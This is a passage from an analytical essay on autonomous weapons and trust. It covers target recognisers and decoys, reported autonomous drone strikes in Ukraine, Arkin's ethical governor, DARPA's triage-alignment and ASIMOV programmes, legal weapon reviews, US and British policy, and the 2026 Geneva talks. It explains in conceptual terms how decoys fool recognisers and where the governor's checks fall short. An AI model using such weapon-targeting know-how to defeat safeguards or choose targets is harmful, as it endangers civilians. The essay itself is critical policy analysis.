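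The expert's example of ten vehicles shows how quickly target trust can go out of date. If a recogniser accepts 90 per cent of real vehicles and 90 per cent of dummies, only one in ten of the objects it accepts will be real. If retraining cuts the share of dummies it accepts to 10 per cent, the proportion rises to one in two. If the enemy then builds better dummies, the proportion may fall back to one in ten, so a hit rate measured accurately in June can be a poor guide to performance in August.

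The attackers may also be slow to notice. A drone with no link sends back no picture of what it hit, so its users have to learn from reconnaissance or the enemy's news reports that their drones have been hitting plywood decoys. They could lower the recogniser's threshold to catch disguised propane tanks, but it would then also accept more water tanks and tanker lorries. Fooling the recogniser only partly protects people on the ground. A drone that fails to find the propane tank still carries a warhead, and if its software keeps searching, the next object on its list may be somewhere a strike would do more harm.

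### Ukraine's own autonomous attacks

Ukraine may have killed people this way two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar in 2024. According to dev.ua, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which the software searched for targets. Nobody received video from them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones later checked the damage and that the count was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

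The claim comes from one person who supplies drones, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, notes that Ukraine officially has no drones that select and attack targets without a person, and prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence that the drones chose their targets well. The piloted drones could be used to count the targets hit, but not to establish which drone had hit each one. Since the count was two soldiers and a truck, most of the ten drones may be unaccounted for.

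Kokhanovskyy described the target profile as "Everything it sees will be killed". An attack with that profile is lawful only if everyone in the area is an enemy soldier and none of them is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, because the law of war protects such soldiers. Everyone in the area may have been an enemy soldier near the front line in 2024, but software that attacks everything it sees has no way to check whether a soldier is surrendering or unable to fight.

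Ukraine has also tested autonomous targeting against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until July 2026. Meduza says there have been no reports of deaths. Both sides' autonomous systems therefore target fuel tanks, and the software that recognises them may be much alike. The legal differences are whose fuel it is and who lives beside it, and people have to find out both before launch.

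It is hard to say how common such attacks are. LB.ua's expert says Ukraine's use of drones with autonomy rose tenfold in half a year, but autonomy can mean anything from navigation to the choice of target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) described drones that decided when and how to attack, which is different from choosing the target.

### Does jamming justify letting the drone choose?

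The main military argument for autonomy is that it lets drones keep working when they are jammed. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. An army that used to hit with one drone in five would hit with three or four in five. Defenders also can't rely on jamming, which costs less than firing interceptors, to stop autonomous drones. Ukraine had used jammers to disable expendable drones, but it had to shoot down the AI Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, Euromaidan Press reports.

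But CSIS's estimate is for navigation, and a drone can navigate by itself without choosing its target. Lock-on and fibre-optic cables also deal with jamming, and they leave the choice of target to a pilot. Onboard selection is needed only when the link will fail before anyone can see the target and nobody knows in advance where the target will be. A rocket launcher moving behind the front meets those conditions, but the propane tank did not, because an operator could have marked it on a photograph before launch and the software could have searched only for that tank.

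Fedorov, the former minister, argues more broadly in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* that robots should fight "wherever possible" because this saves soldiers' lives. In Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA*, he adds that Russia will build drones without links anyway, so Ukraine should build them first and regulate them afterwards. This is a serious argument for a country fighting for survival to use such weapons, but it gives no reason to trust them. Their speed helps against a fast-moving target, but Mako warns that two sides with autonomous swarms could escalate before anyone had time to stop them.

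Human error is a better argument for trusting the machine. CSIS points out that recognisers don't suffer from fatigue or stress and don't depend on a pilot's skill. LB.ua's expert says good ones work much better than people, but gives no figures. People do make terrible mistakes, sometimes because they are exhausted. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, admits to one in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the shot, which wounded two Rangers.

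Ramos nevertheless wants a person to make the decision, with AI flagging contradictions in the evidence. The 2009 shooting is weak support for this, since human judgement failed there. Ramos's example of a child crouching by a road is stronger. The child could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and correctly labelling the child a "person" does not establish which. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is much less to misread. There is far more to misread at a petrol station beside an apartment building.

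Ramos also told the commander at once whose decision it had been. Mako expects it to become harder to establish who made such a decision, because a drone without a link may leave no operator logs or video. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky to find an unencrypted list of objects, which is fairly direct evidence of what somebody wanted the drone to attack and has no equivalent for a pilot's intentions. They may not be able to read such a list next time, since encryption is easy to add and the Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July had a circuit meant to destroy it when someone opened the cover.

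## Programming a machine to follow rules and share its users' values

The code in the Molniya drones listed objects to attack. Some engineers have instead tried to program rules that stop an unlawful attack before the weapon fires. Others have tried to match a machine's priorities to those of the people who rely on it. Both approaches are meant to give people reason to trust that a machine will act legally and ethically, but both depend on information that the machine can't check.

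### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the best-known attempt to program the law of war into a weapon. His group built a prototype "ethical governor" with money from the US Army and demonstrated it on a simulated drone in 2009. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and blocks any attack that fails its tests.

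The tests use rules called constraints. Constraints that forbid an action come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may or must fire. Those that require an action come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a description for the operator and a logical formula for the software. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when the software has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Commanders can change the rules of engagement for each mission, but changing a rule based on the law of war requires special two-key permission.

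Someone must first authorise lethal force and accept responsibility for it. The governor then runs four tests:

1. The recogniser's certainty about the target must reach a threshold that the users set before the mission.
2. No forbidding constraint may apply.
3. At least one obligating constraint must apply.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point must be able to destroy the target with acceptable civilian harm.

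In symbols, the weapon fires only if

λ ≥ τ, and F₁ … Fₘ are all false, and at least one of O₁ … Oₙ is true, and H ≤ Hmax(N)

Here λ is the certainty, τ is the threshold, the Fs are the forbidding constraints, the Os are the obligating constraints, H is the estimated civilian harm, and Hmax is the most harm allowed for a target of military importance N. If any test fails, the governor withholds fire and reports the reason.

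The obligation test makes the governor stricter than the law in one respect. The governor holds fire unless the rules of engagement require an attack, while the law often permits soldiers to attack an enemy convoy without requiring them to.

### A convoy near a hospital

In one demonstration, the simulated drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. Arkin's group had set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

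| Test | Result | What the governor could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Passed | Whether the vehicles were really hostile, and whether the certainty figure was accurate |
| Prohibitions | None applied | Whether its data included every protected building nearby |
| Obligation | "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applied | Whether the person who wrote that rule had a lawful reason |
| Civilian harm | Found a release point for a bomb that spared both buildings but might kill people in the taxi | The blast radii, the number of people nearby and the convoy's military importance |

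The convoy ranked 2 on a five-point scale of importance, which allowed a low level of civilian harm. Rank 1 allows none, ranks 3 and 4 allow a medium level, and rank 5 allows a high level. Since "high" is the top of the harm scale, the limit can't stop an attack on a target ranked 5. These values were hypothetical, but a real governor would also need someone to fill in such a table before the mission. That person would make the proportionality judgement, and the software would only apply it.

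The governor can also miss less harmful options, because it tries the most effective weapon first and stops when it finds an acceptable shot. In the demonstration's invented figures, a bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy but could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. Four Hellfires together would have had a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴, if their results were independent) and might have spared the taxi. The duty of precautions requires an attacker to consider less harmful means, and the governor never compared the two options, though a commander who did could still reasonably choose the bomb. A different search order would fix this fairly easily.

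The apartment building is a harder problem. The software protected it by keeping it outside the radius of structural damage, which was 500 feet for the bomb. A building 1,000 feet from the impact would pass that check even though its residents were well inside the radius for civilian casualties. Whether the software accounted for them would depend on the casualty estimate, and therefore on the assumed number of people at home.

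### What the rules leave to other people

In another demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. If the cemetery had been missing from the drone's data, the attack would presumably have passed that test, because the software enforces a prohibition only when it has evidence that the prohibition applies. Designers could instead require proof that no protected site is nearby, but the drone would then hardly ever fire in most towns.

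Arkin's group acknowledged that the design assumes machines will eventually identify targets accurately in war. If they can't, the governor will apply its rules to false information, however good the rules are. It would probably not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because Patriot's computer would still have misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement permitted self-defence. The governor also wouldn't help much if a government wanted to hit petrol stations, since that government would write the obligating constraints.

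Even so, the governor could prevent some unlawful attacks. It would apply the same rules throughout a long night, and its record of which constraint stopped an attack would help investigators. Operators could override it, because each constraint has a setting that makes it inactive. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) discusses the consequences of such overrides and describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor, meant to make responsibility for lethal force explicit before a mission. Arkin told Paul Hyman, a science writer, that a message would go to military lawyers for later review, which might discourage illegal attacks. This seems the most promising part of the design, because it leaves a named person answerable.

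Arkin didn't know whether the Pentagon would use any of it. Arkin told Hyman that researchers finish the project, hand it in and "get little or no feedback".

### In the Moment

The governor's rules are the same for every user. DARPA's In the Moment programme instead tests whether people hand over more decisions to software that shares their priorities. It uses medical triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first when medics can't treat everyone at once, because experts often disagree about it and there may be no right answer. The software is not a weapon, but the results are relevant to whether shared values produce trust.

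DARPA (2022) planned two years of work on triage in small units and then 18 months on mass casualties. The contractors Kitware and Parallax would write the decision-making software, and a third, CACI, would run the evaluation (DARPA, 2023). In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) describes a score for how closely a program's decisions match those of the person who has to trust it.

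The software can be set to different priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios in which each possible answer is labelled high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a language model scores each option on the relevant attributes, and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation. In a simplified example, treating a comrade first scores 0.8 for favouring one's own unit, and treating a stranger first scores 0.2. If a medic's score is 0.3, the software recommends treating the stranger first, because 0.2 is closer to 0.3.

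McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report an experiment with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes:

- how far people favour patients who weren't to blame for the situation
- how far they favour their own unit
- how much weight they give to their own safety
- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have

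Participants then rated their trust in decision-makers whose choices were close to or far from their own, or were produced by baseline software that the researchers hadn't matched to anyone.

People trusted a decision-maker more when its choices resembled theirs, but the correlation was weak (about 0.22), which suggests that similarity accounted for around 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between matched and baseline software, they picked the matched version 85 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because a small advantage can decide most choices when the options are otherwise alike. The forced choice doesn't show how often a medic would use either program instead of deciding alone.

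*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for the same programme, with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When the AI made the same choice as a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. If half of the participants would give a high rating to an AI that disagreed with them, about 65 per cent would give one to an AI that agreed. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, which is worrying because people most need to understand a recommendation when it differs from their own.

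British researchers repeated the test with military medics in October 2025. They told the medics only afterwards that the decision-maker was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. This keeps opinions about AI from affecting the answers, but the medics may have thought they were deciding whether to trust a colleague. Dstl had not published the findings when it described the trial in March 2026.

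By January 2026 the programme's second phase had moved from mass casualties to cybersecurity. Kitware says DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions to the software, up from 60 per cent in the first phase. This is a questionable measure of success, because the experiments with medics and civilians measured how similar the software was to its users, not how good its decisions were.

### When shared values are the wrong values

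Sharing its users' values can even be a flaw in a system. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers. Dstl's example of favouring one's own side assumes comparable injuries, so the preference only decides between patients with similar needs. But some medics may favour a comrade over an enemy prisoner who is more badly hurt. They would trust software that copied this preference, but it would help them break the law.

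DARPA's stated aim is to match software to trusted experts, which is safer than matching it to whoever is using it. Someone must still choose the experts and check that they deserve that trust. Combining this approach with Arkin's seems better than using either alone. No user's profile could change the legal limits, and personal priorities would apply only within them.

### ASIMOV

DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), tries to measure whether a machine is ready for an ethically difficult situation. It does not build weapons or control software. The name refers to Isaac Asimov, who wrote science fiction about robots that obeyed three laws, often with bad results. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, to develop benchmarks and simulated worlds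 that can generate many versions of a scenario at increasing levels of ethical difficulty.

The benchmarks are supposed to measure both the difficulty of the situation and the machine's readiness for it. A radar truck alone in a field would presumably be an easy case. A truck beside an apartment block would be harder, and harder still if an ambulance were approaching and smoke partly blocked the drone camera's view. If a drone acted properly in 99 per cent of easy cases and 60 per cent of hard ones, a commander would have a good reason to use it only in open country.

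The benchmark needs an answer key, but qualified people disagree about hard cases. If two military lawyers agreed on 80 per cent of the hard scenarios, a machine that matched one of them 95 per cent of the time would have learned that lawyer's opinions, which may not be right. The benchmark could leave out the disputed scenarios, but those are probably where a commander most needs guidance.

DARPA's *ASIMOV* defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel, and it makes obedience to the commander's intent a key part of the work. A drone that carried out an order to burn petrol stations beside people's homes would score well on obedience. The benchmark therefore needs a separate measure of lawfulness, and a good score on one shouldn't make up for a bad score on the other.

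ASIMOV's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in 2024, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible". Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme and compares its goal to technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. The 24 months would end around the close of 2026. DARPA's programme page still presents the benchmarks as an aim and reports no results.

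### Whose values?

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed value-sensitive design for computer systems. Designers using this method first identify who will use a technology and who else it will affect. They then work out which values are at stake, study what those people think, and examine how particular features support or obstruct the values. For a weapon, the people affected include civilians who live where it searches. Their safety depends on settings, such as a recogniser's threshold, that seem technical but that designers can't choose on engineering grounds alone.

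In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) applied the method to a survey of 239 military and civilian staff at the Dutch defence ministry. Respondents read about a drone with a human operator, an autonomous weapon, or an autonomous weapon that could plan and set its own goals. The actions and the outcome were the same in each case.

The staff had more trust and confidence in the human-operated drone, felt less anxious about it and thought it showed more respect for human dignity. But they considered the autonomous weapons' actions equally fair and had similar expectations of their future actions. This suggests the lower trust didn't come mainly from doubts about performance, so better accuracy might do little to close the gap.

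Respondents attributed more thought, free will and goal-setting to the autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone, even when the description mentioned no such abilities. This contradicted another of Verdiesen's predictions, that soldiers would see an autonomous weapon as a tool without mental states.

In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2019) compared military staff with civilians. Both groups were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about human-operated drones and thought autonomous weapons respected human dignity less. The scenario probably meant different things to the two groups, though, because it involved an insurgent driving a fast car carrying weapons, which soldiers who had served abroad might recognise and most civilians would not. The Dutch ministry sample was also small, and 32 more people answered about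 the basic autonomous weapon than about the human-operated drone, perhaps because some lost interest when they found that their survey was about an ordinary drone.

None of this settles whose values designers should use. The surveys covered people in north-western Europe and the United States, who are much less likely to encounter an autonomous weapon than people in a war zone. Wider surveys would help, but a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority, so a survey can't replace the law's protection of civilians. Dignity is also difficult to build into a machine. If people object to any machine deciding to kill, extra constraints won't satisfy them, and only a design in which a person decides respects their view.

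### Roff and Danks on the limits of reliability

Roff, a political theorist, and Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, argue in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* that even a good test record would not be enough to justify trusting a truly autonomous weapon. They distinguish between thin trust, which means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, and thick trust, which means knowing why someone acts, so that one can predict what they will do in a situation nobody has trained for. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in each other because training can't cover everything that happens in battle.

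The argument concerns machines that recognise changes in context and make plans of their own, which Roff and Danks expected in the near future. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a machine is useful because it can do new things in new situations.
2. Its past behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it will do next, so thin trust is hard to justify.
3. Thick trust requires knowing its reasons, but it has no human beliefs or desires, and soldiers seldom know what it has instead.
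4. Soldiers therefore can't properly trust it under current training and doctrine, and more autonomy brings less trust.

They suggest three remedies and think armies may need all of them. A specialist soldier could act as the machine's handler, much as a dog handler does, and serve as a liaison between it and the unit. The whole unit could train with the machine in boot camp or on low-risk missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them.

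In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order doesn't know how the robot will move or what it will treat as hostile. Danks therefore wants users to know what a system prioritizes, and wants a person to decide whether to launch it, because it may be impossible to recall.

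### Can a machine be more than reliable?

The opposing view is that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it morally, so they should place moral trust in those who design, buy and launch it, and in the institutions that hold them to account. On this view, unpredictability is a reason to restrict a weapon. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly argues that unreliability affects where and how armies may use such weapons but doesn't support a blanket conclusion about them.

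Engineers usually talk about trust in a machine, while lawyers talk about control over it. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, McFarland proposes that the law set the limits of a machine's behaviour, and that designers make sure operators never have to trust it beyond those limits. A commander who sends the radar drone to search an empty valley for 20 minutes has to trust it with much less than one who sends it over villages for two hours.

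*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* supports this mathematically. Delegating every possible problem to an agent requires almost perfect agreement on values, but delegating a particular kind of problem can be rational even when the agent's values differ a good deal from the user's, if the agent is accurate enough or can do things the user can't. A weapon that plans its own missions through a city would need to come close to sharing its crew's views about civilians, but one confined to hunting radars at sea wouldn't.

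The cases from Iraq and Ukraine mostly support the reliance view. A Patriot handler could have warned the crew that the computer tended to misclassify descending aircraft as missiles. That warning would have been valuable, but it concerns the system's mechanism rather than its values, and the Army already knew about the problem from testing. The drone over Zaporizhzhia seems to have been searching for what its users wanted it to attack. A soldier who knew its priorities would have known what to expect, but the moral objection would still have been to the people who set them.

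But institutions can also fail. After the Army's handling of Patriot's known fault, a soldier could fairly question being told to trust the institution. Trust in an institution is also not a way to predict what a planning machine will do in a village unlike anything in its tests, and Roff and Danks are right that someone has to make that prediction. Roff later told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that an organisation's culture, incentives and training determine how people use a machine, which connects the two positions.

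The disagreement is clearest for systems that learn. With Arkin's governor, a handler can read the constraints, so knowing the machine's "values" means knowing its rules. A machine that has learned its behaviour may have no list of rules to read. Its dispositions would then be patterns that people infer from what it does, and thick trust would rest on much the same evidence as thin trust, but from more varied situations. Thick trust would still add something if those patterns predicted behaviour in new situations better than a test record did.

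Researchers could test that. McVay and colleagues report that their measures of medics' priorities predicted what the medics did in freer, more realistic virtual-reality exercises, such as whom they treated first. An army could run a similar test by asking a weapon's handler and its test engineers to predict what the weapon would do in a set of unfamiliar simulated missions. The case for a liaison officer would be weak if the handler did no better than the engineers. If the handler did much better, armies would have a good reason to train handlers, whether or not anyone called the result trust in the machine's values.

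## Legal reviews, military directives and the Geneva talks

Most people who depend on a weapon cannot inspect its software or question its designers. They rely on lawyers and officials to do this for them, and on governments to agree on limits. The degree of legal-ethical trust that this reliance justifies depends largely on who can check these institutions' work and who can reverse it.

### The radar drone goes to the lawyers

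Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". A state bound by the protocol would have to do this if it wanted to buy the drone that hunts for truck-mounted radars.

The protocol lets the state choose the reviewers, who are usually military or ministry lawyers advised by engineers and operators. To review this drone, they would need the target profile, the test reports, the instructions for crews, and a description of where and for how long the army plans to use it.

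The lawyers would first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for poison gas and blinding lasers. A drone with an ordinary explosive warhead would pass. They would then ask whether the drone causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users can't aim it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects. The review of a rifle could largely end there, because the soldier who fires it decides whom to shoot. Because the drone automates part of that decision, the lawyers also have to ask whether a commander could use it while complying with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

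If testers fly the drone past 600 civilian trucks and it attacks none, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 0.5 per cent per truck. At that rate, and if errors are independent, a desert mission that passes two trucks has about a 1 per cent chance of attacking at least one, and a mission over villages that passes 100 has a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The real risk may be far lower, but 600 passes are too few to show that.

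Sensible lawyers would therefore approve the drone with conditions, such as that it operate only in open country, search for no more than 20 minutes, and attack only when it detects radar emissions. They could also reject it or ask for more tests. Approval covers the weapon's normal, expected use, so the commander still has to judge before launch whether a particular attack is lawful.

### When the software changes

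A year later, crews complain that the drone misses radars under camouflage nets, so the manufacturer retrains the recogniser. The drone now finds 90 per cent of netted radars, up from 60, but it also attacks 2 per cent of lorries with canvas covers, which the old version ignored. The army sees a better hit rate, but the drone no longer behaves as described in the evidence the lawyers relied on.

Article 36 doesn't specify how much an existing weapon must change before it counts as new. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, would have had states review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. That threshold is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether an update crosses it without testing. After each retraining, engineers would have to rerun a fixed set of tests, including some with canvas-covered lorries,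 and tell the lawyers if the results got worse for any kind of civilian object.

Learning in the field is harder to review. If each drone adjusts its recogniser after every flight, two initially identical drones may soon behave differently, and neither will match the version the lawyers approved. The lawyers could insist that a drone store what it learns and not use it until someone has tested it on the ground. Under a weaker provision in the 2025 draft, a system shouldn't be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

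Governments haven't settled either point. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, France listed both among the matters that still needed work. The United States agreed that the experts had run out of time to decide when and how states should review modified systems.

### Who must hold a review, and who can read it

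About 175 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not. The United States still reviews its weapons under its own rules. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the experts' talks that each state would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. It added that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

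The protocol doesn't require a state to publish a review, or even to announce that it has held one, and only a minority of its parties have described a regular procedure. Britain has published an account of how its military lawyers review weapons, but it doesn't routinely publish their conclusions. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy could use a list of objects that a recognition system mistakes for a radar to design decoys. But a review that outsiders can't read gives them little reason for trust, especially when the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon. A ministry could safely publish how many weapons its lawyers had rejected or restricted, which would be informative even if the total after twenty years was zero.

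### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It doesn't ban weapons that act without a human in the loop, though people often say it does. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Pentagon doesn't take to mean that a person must approve each target. Someone who decides where, when and why to launch the radar drone may have exercised enough judgement, even if the drone picks the truck.

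The 2023 text relies mainly on senior approval and testing. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. If the system's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. A variant with substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings may also need fresh approval from the senior officials, which addresses the camouflage-net problem more clearly than Article 36 does.

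Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack don't need the senior review, provided that they target objects and not people. This exception covers much of what Patriot does. For other weapons, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. An autonomous weapon that targets people isn't forbidden, but it needs the officials' approval.

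Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that the United States was pushing to deploy fully autonomous AI-guided weapons, while a senior special operations officer warned troops to be "careful" that AI used violence only where they intended it. The directive's 2023 text already allows such weapons once the required officials have approved them, so the push didn't depend on repealing it.

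### British policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's defence ministry, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean a person watching in real time or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The ministry deliberately did not set one level of control for every system.

Semafor reports that by June 2026 British officials were considering whether to drop requirements that people always choose the targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop." The published policy was already looser, since it allows a person to set limits without choosing each target. Dropping the requirements would still matter, because it would remove a check that the public could easily understand and leave a phrase whose meaning depends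 on what officials consider appropriate. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's plans partly because the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry can't show whether letting machines choose targets has increased or reduced that harm.

The official's argument, like the former Ukrainian minister Fedorov's case for robots, is about military advantage. It is not a reason to think that the machine will choose well, and it could also be made against any restraint that an enemy ignores.

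### Limits that their users can change

Civilians who live near the front need to know how an army will use a weapon on its worst day of the war. If the army can drop its published limits whenever it likes, those limits show only what it intends now. It is most likely to drop them under pressure, when it is using the weapon most.

Even in peacetime, the risk that a government will abandon a rule governing a weapon adds up over the years. If a weapon stays in service for 20 years and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a new minister abandons the rule, the rule has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving all 20 years (0.95²⁰). Someone who trusts the weapon because of the rule should therefore trust it less the longer they need to rely on it.

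| Limit on the radar drone | Who can remove it | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Search area set before launch | The crew | Nothing |
| Rule fixed in the software | Whoever can issue a new version | Nothing, unless they can inspect it |
| Pentagon directive | The Pentagon's leaders | Congress must hear within 30 days |
| Protocol to the weapons convention | The government, by withdrawing | A year's public notice |

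Arkin's ethical governor had locks of this kind, which made its legal rules harder to change than its mission orders. Since the end of 2023, the law has required that Congress be told of changes to Directive 3000.09, but Congress doesn't have to approve them. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the Geneva talks take place, a state that gives notice of withdrawal while at war stays bound for a year or until the war ends, whichever is later. This is valuable because it stops states from leaving during a war, when they are most tempted to.

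No limit is completely fixed. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. But they had to announce it six months ahead, so their neighbours could object and civilians could know. A permanent limit can also be broken. The law that protects civilians bound Russia throughout, and its drone still flew at a petrol station beside an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia. Armies also sometimes have good reasons to change a rule, for instance when tests show that a restriction is getting people killed. The case for making limits hard to change is therefore strongest for the few that an army should never need to drop.

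### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts held 30 days of formal meetings on the "elements of an instrument", a phrase chosen to leave open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its report early on 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

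The elements, which are not binding, describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirm that humanitarian law applies to it, and state that compliance requires human control and judgement. They also cover measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

The description is based on a system's capabilities rather than its intended use. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how it treats groups of targets a few hours before the text was adopted without a vote. Soldiers who identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it have determined the targets themselves, but if they give the weapon a category and it decides which objects to attack, it counts as autonomous. The radar drone, which attacks any matching truck in a district, is therefore covered. A Patriot battery probably is too, even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode,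 because it can fire by itself.

A good deal was cut from the text in its last two days. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others then insisted on further changes. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covered humanitarian law but not the rest of international law. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks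 in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

The agreed text no longer refers explicitly to predictability and reliability. This is the change that matters most for trust, because lawyers use engineers' test results on these qualities to judge whether a weapon is lawful. States can still test for them, and a careful review would include such tests.

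### The November mandate

In November the convention's parties met to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines, drafted over five years, and Russia held up the first day by blocking the agenda, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

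On 21 November, countries at the UN talks agreed to let the experts develop an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. The experts will recommend its legal form in 2028, A News reports, so it is not yet clear whether it will be binding. The conference president told reporters that some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

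News reports differ on what France and Germany wanted. IBTimes UK lists them among at least 50 countries that sought a strict timetable for binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, lists them among the countries that favoured a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work with others on something everyone could support, which may explain why reporters placed it on both sides.

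A large majority of states wanted more, and in October 163 of them had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country can block a decision. The Assembly could start its own treaty talks if the experts fail. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the main builders of these weapons might stay out. It could still give an army's allies a reason to refuse to join certain attacks, and civilians in member states would have a limit on these weapons that their own defence ministry couldn't quietly revise.

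### The two bans that the Red Cross wants

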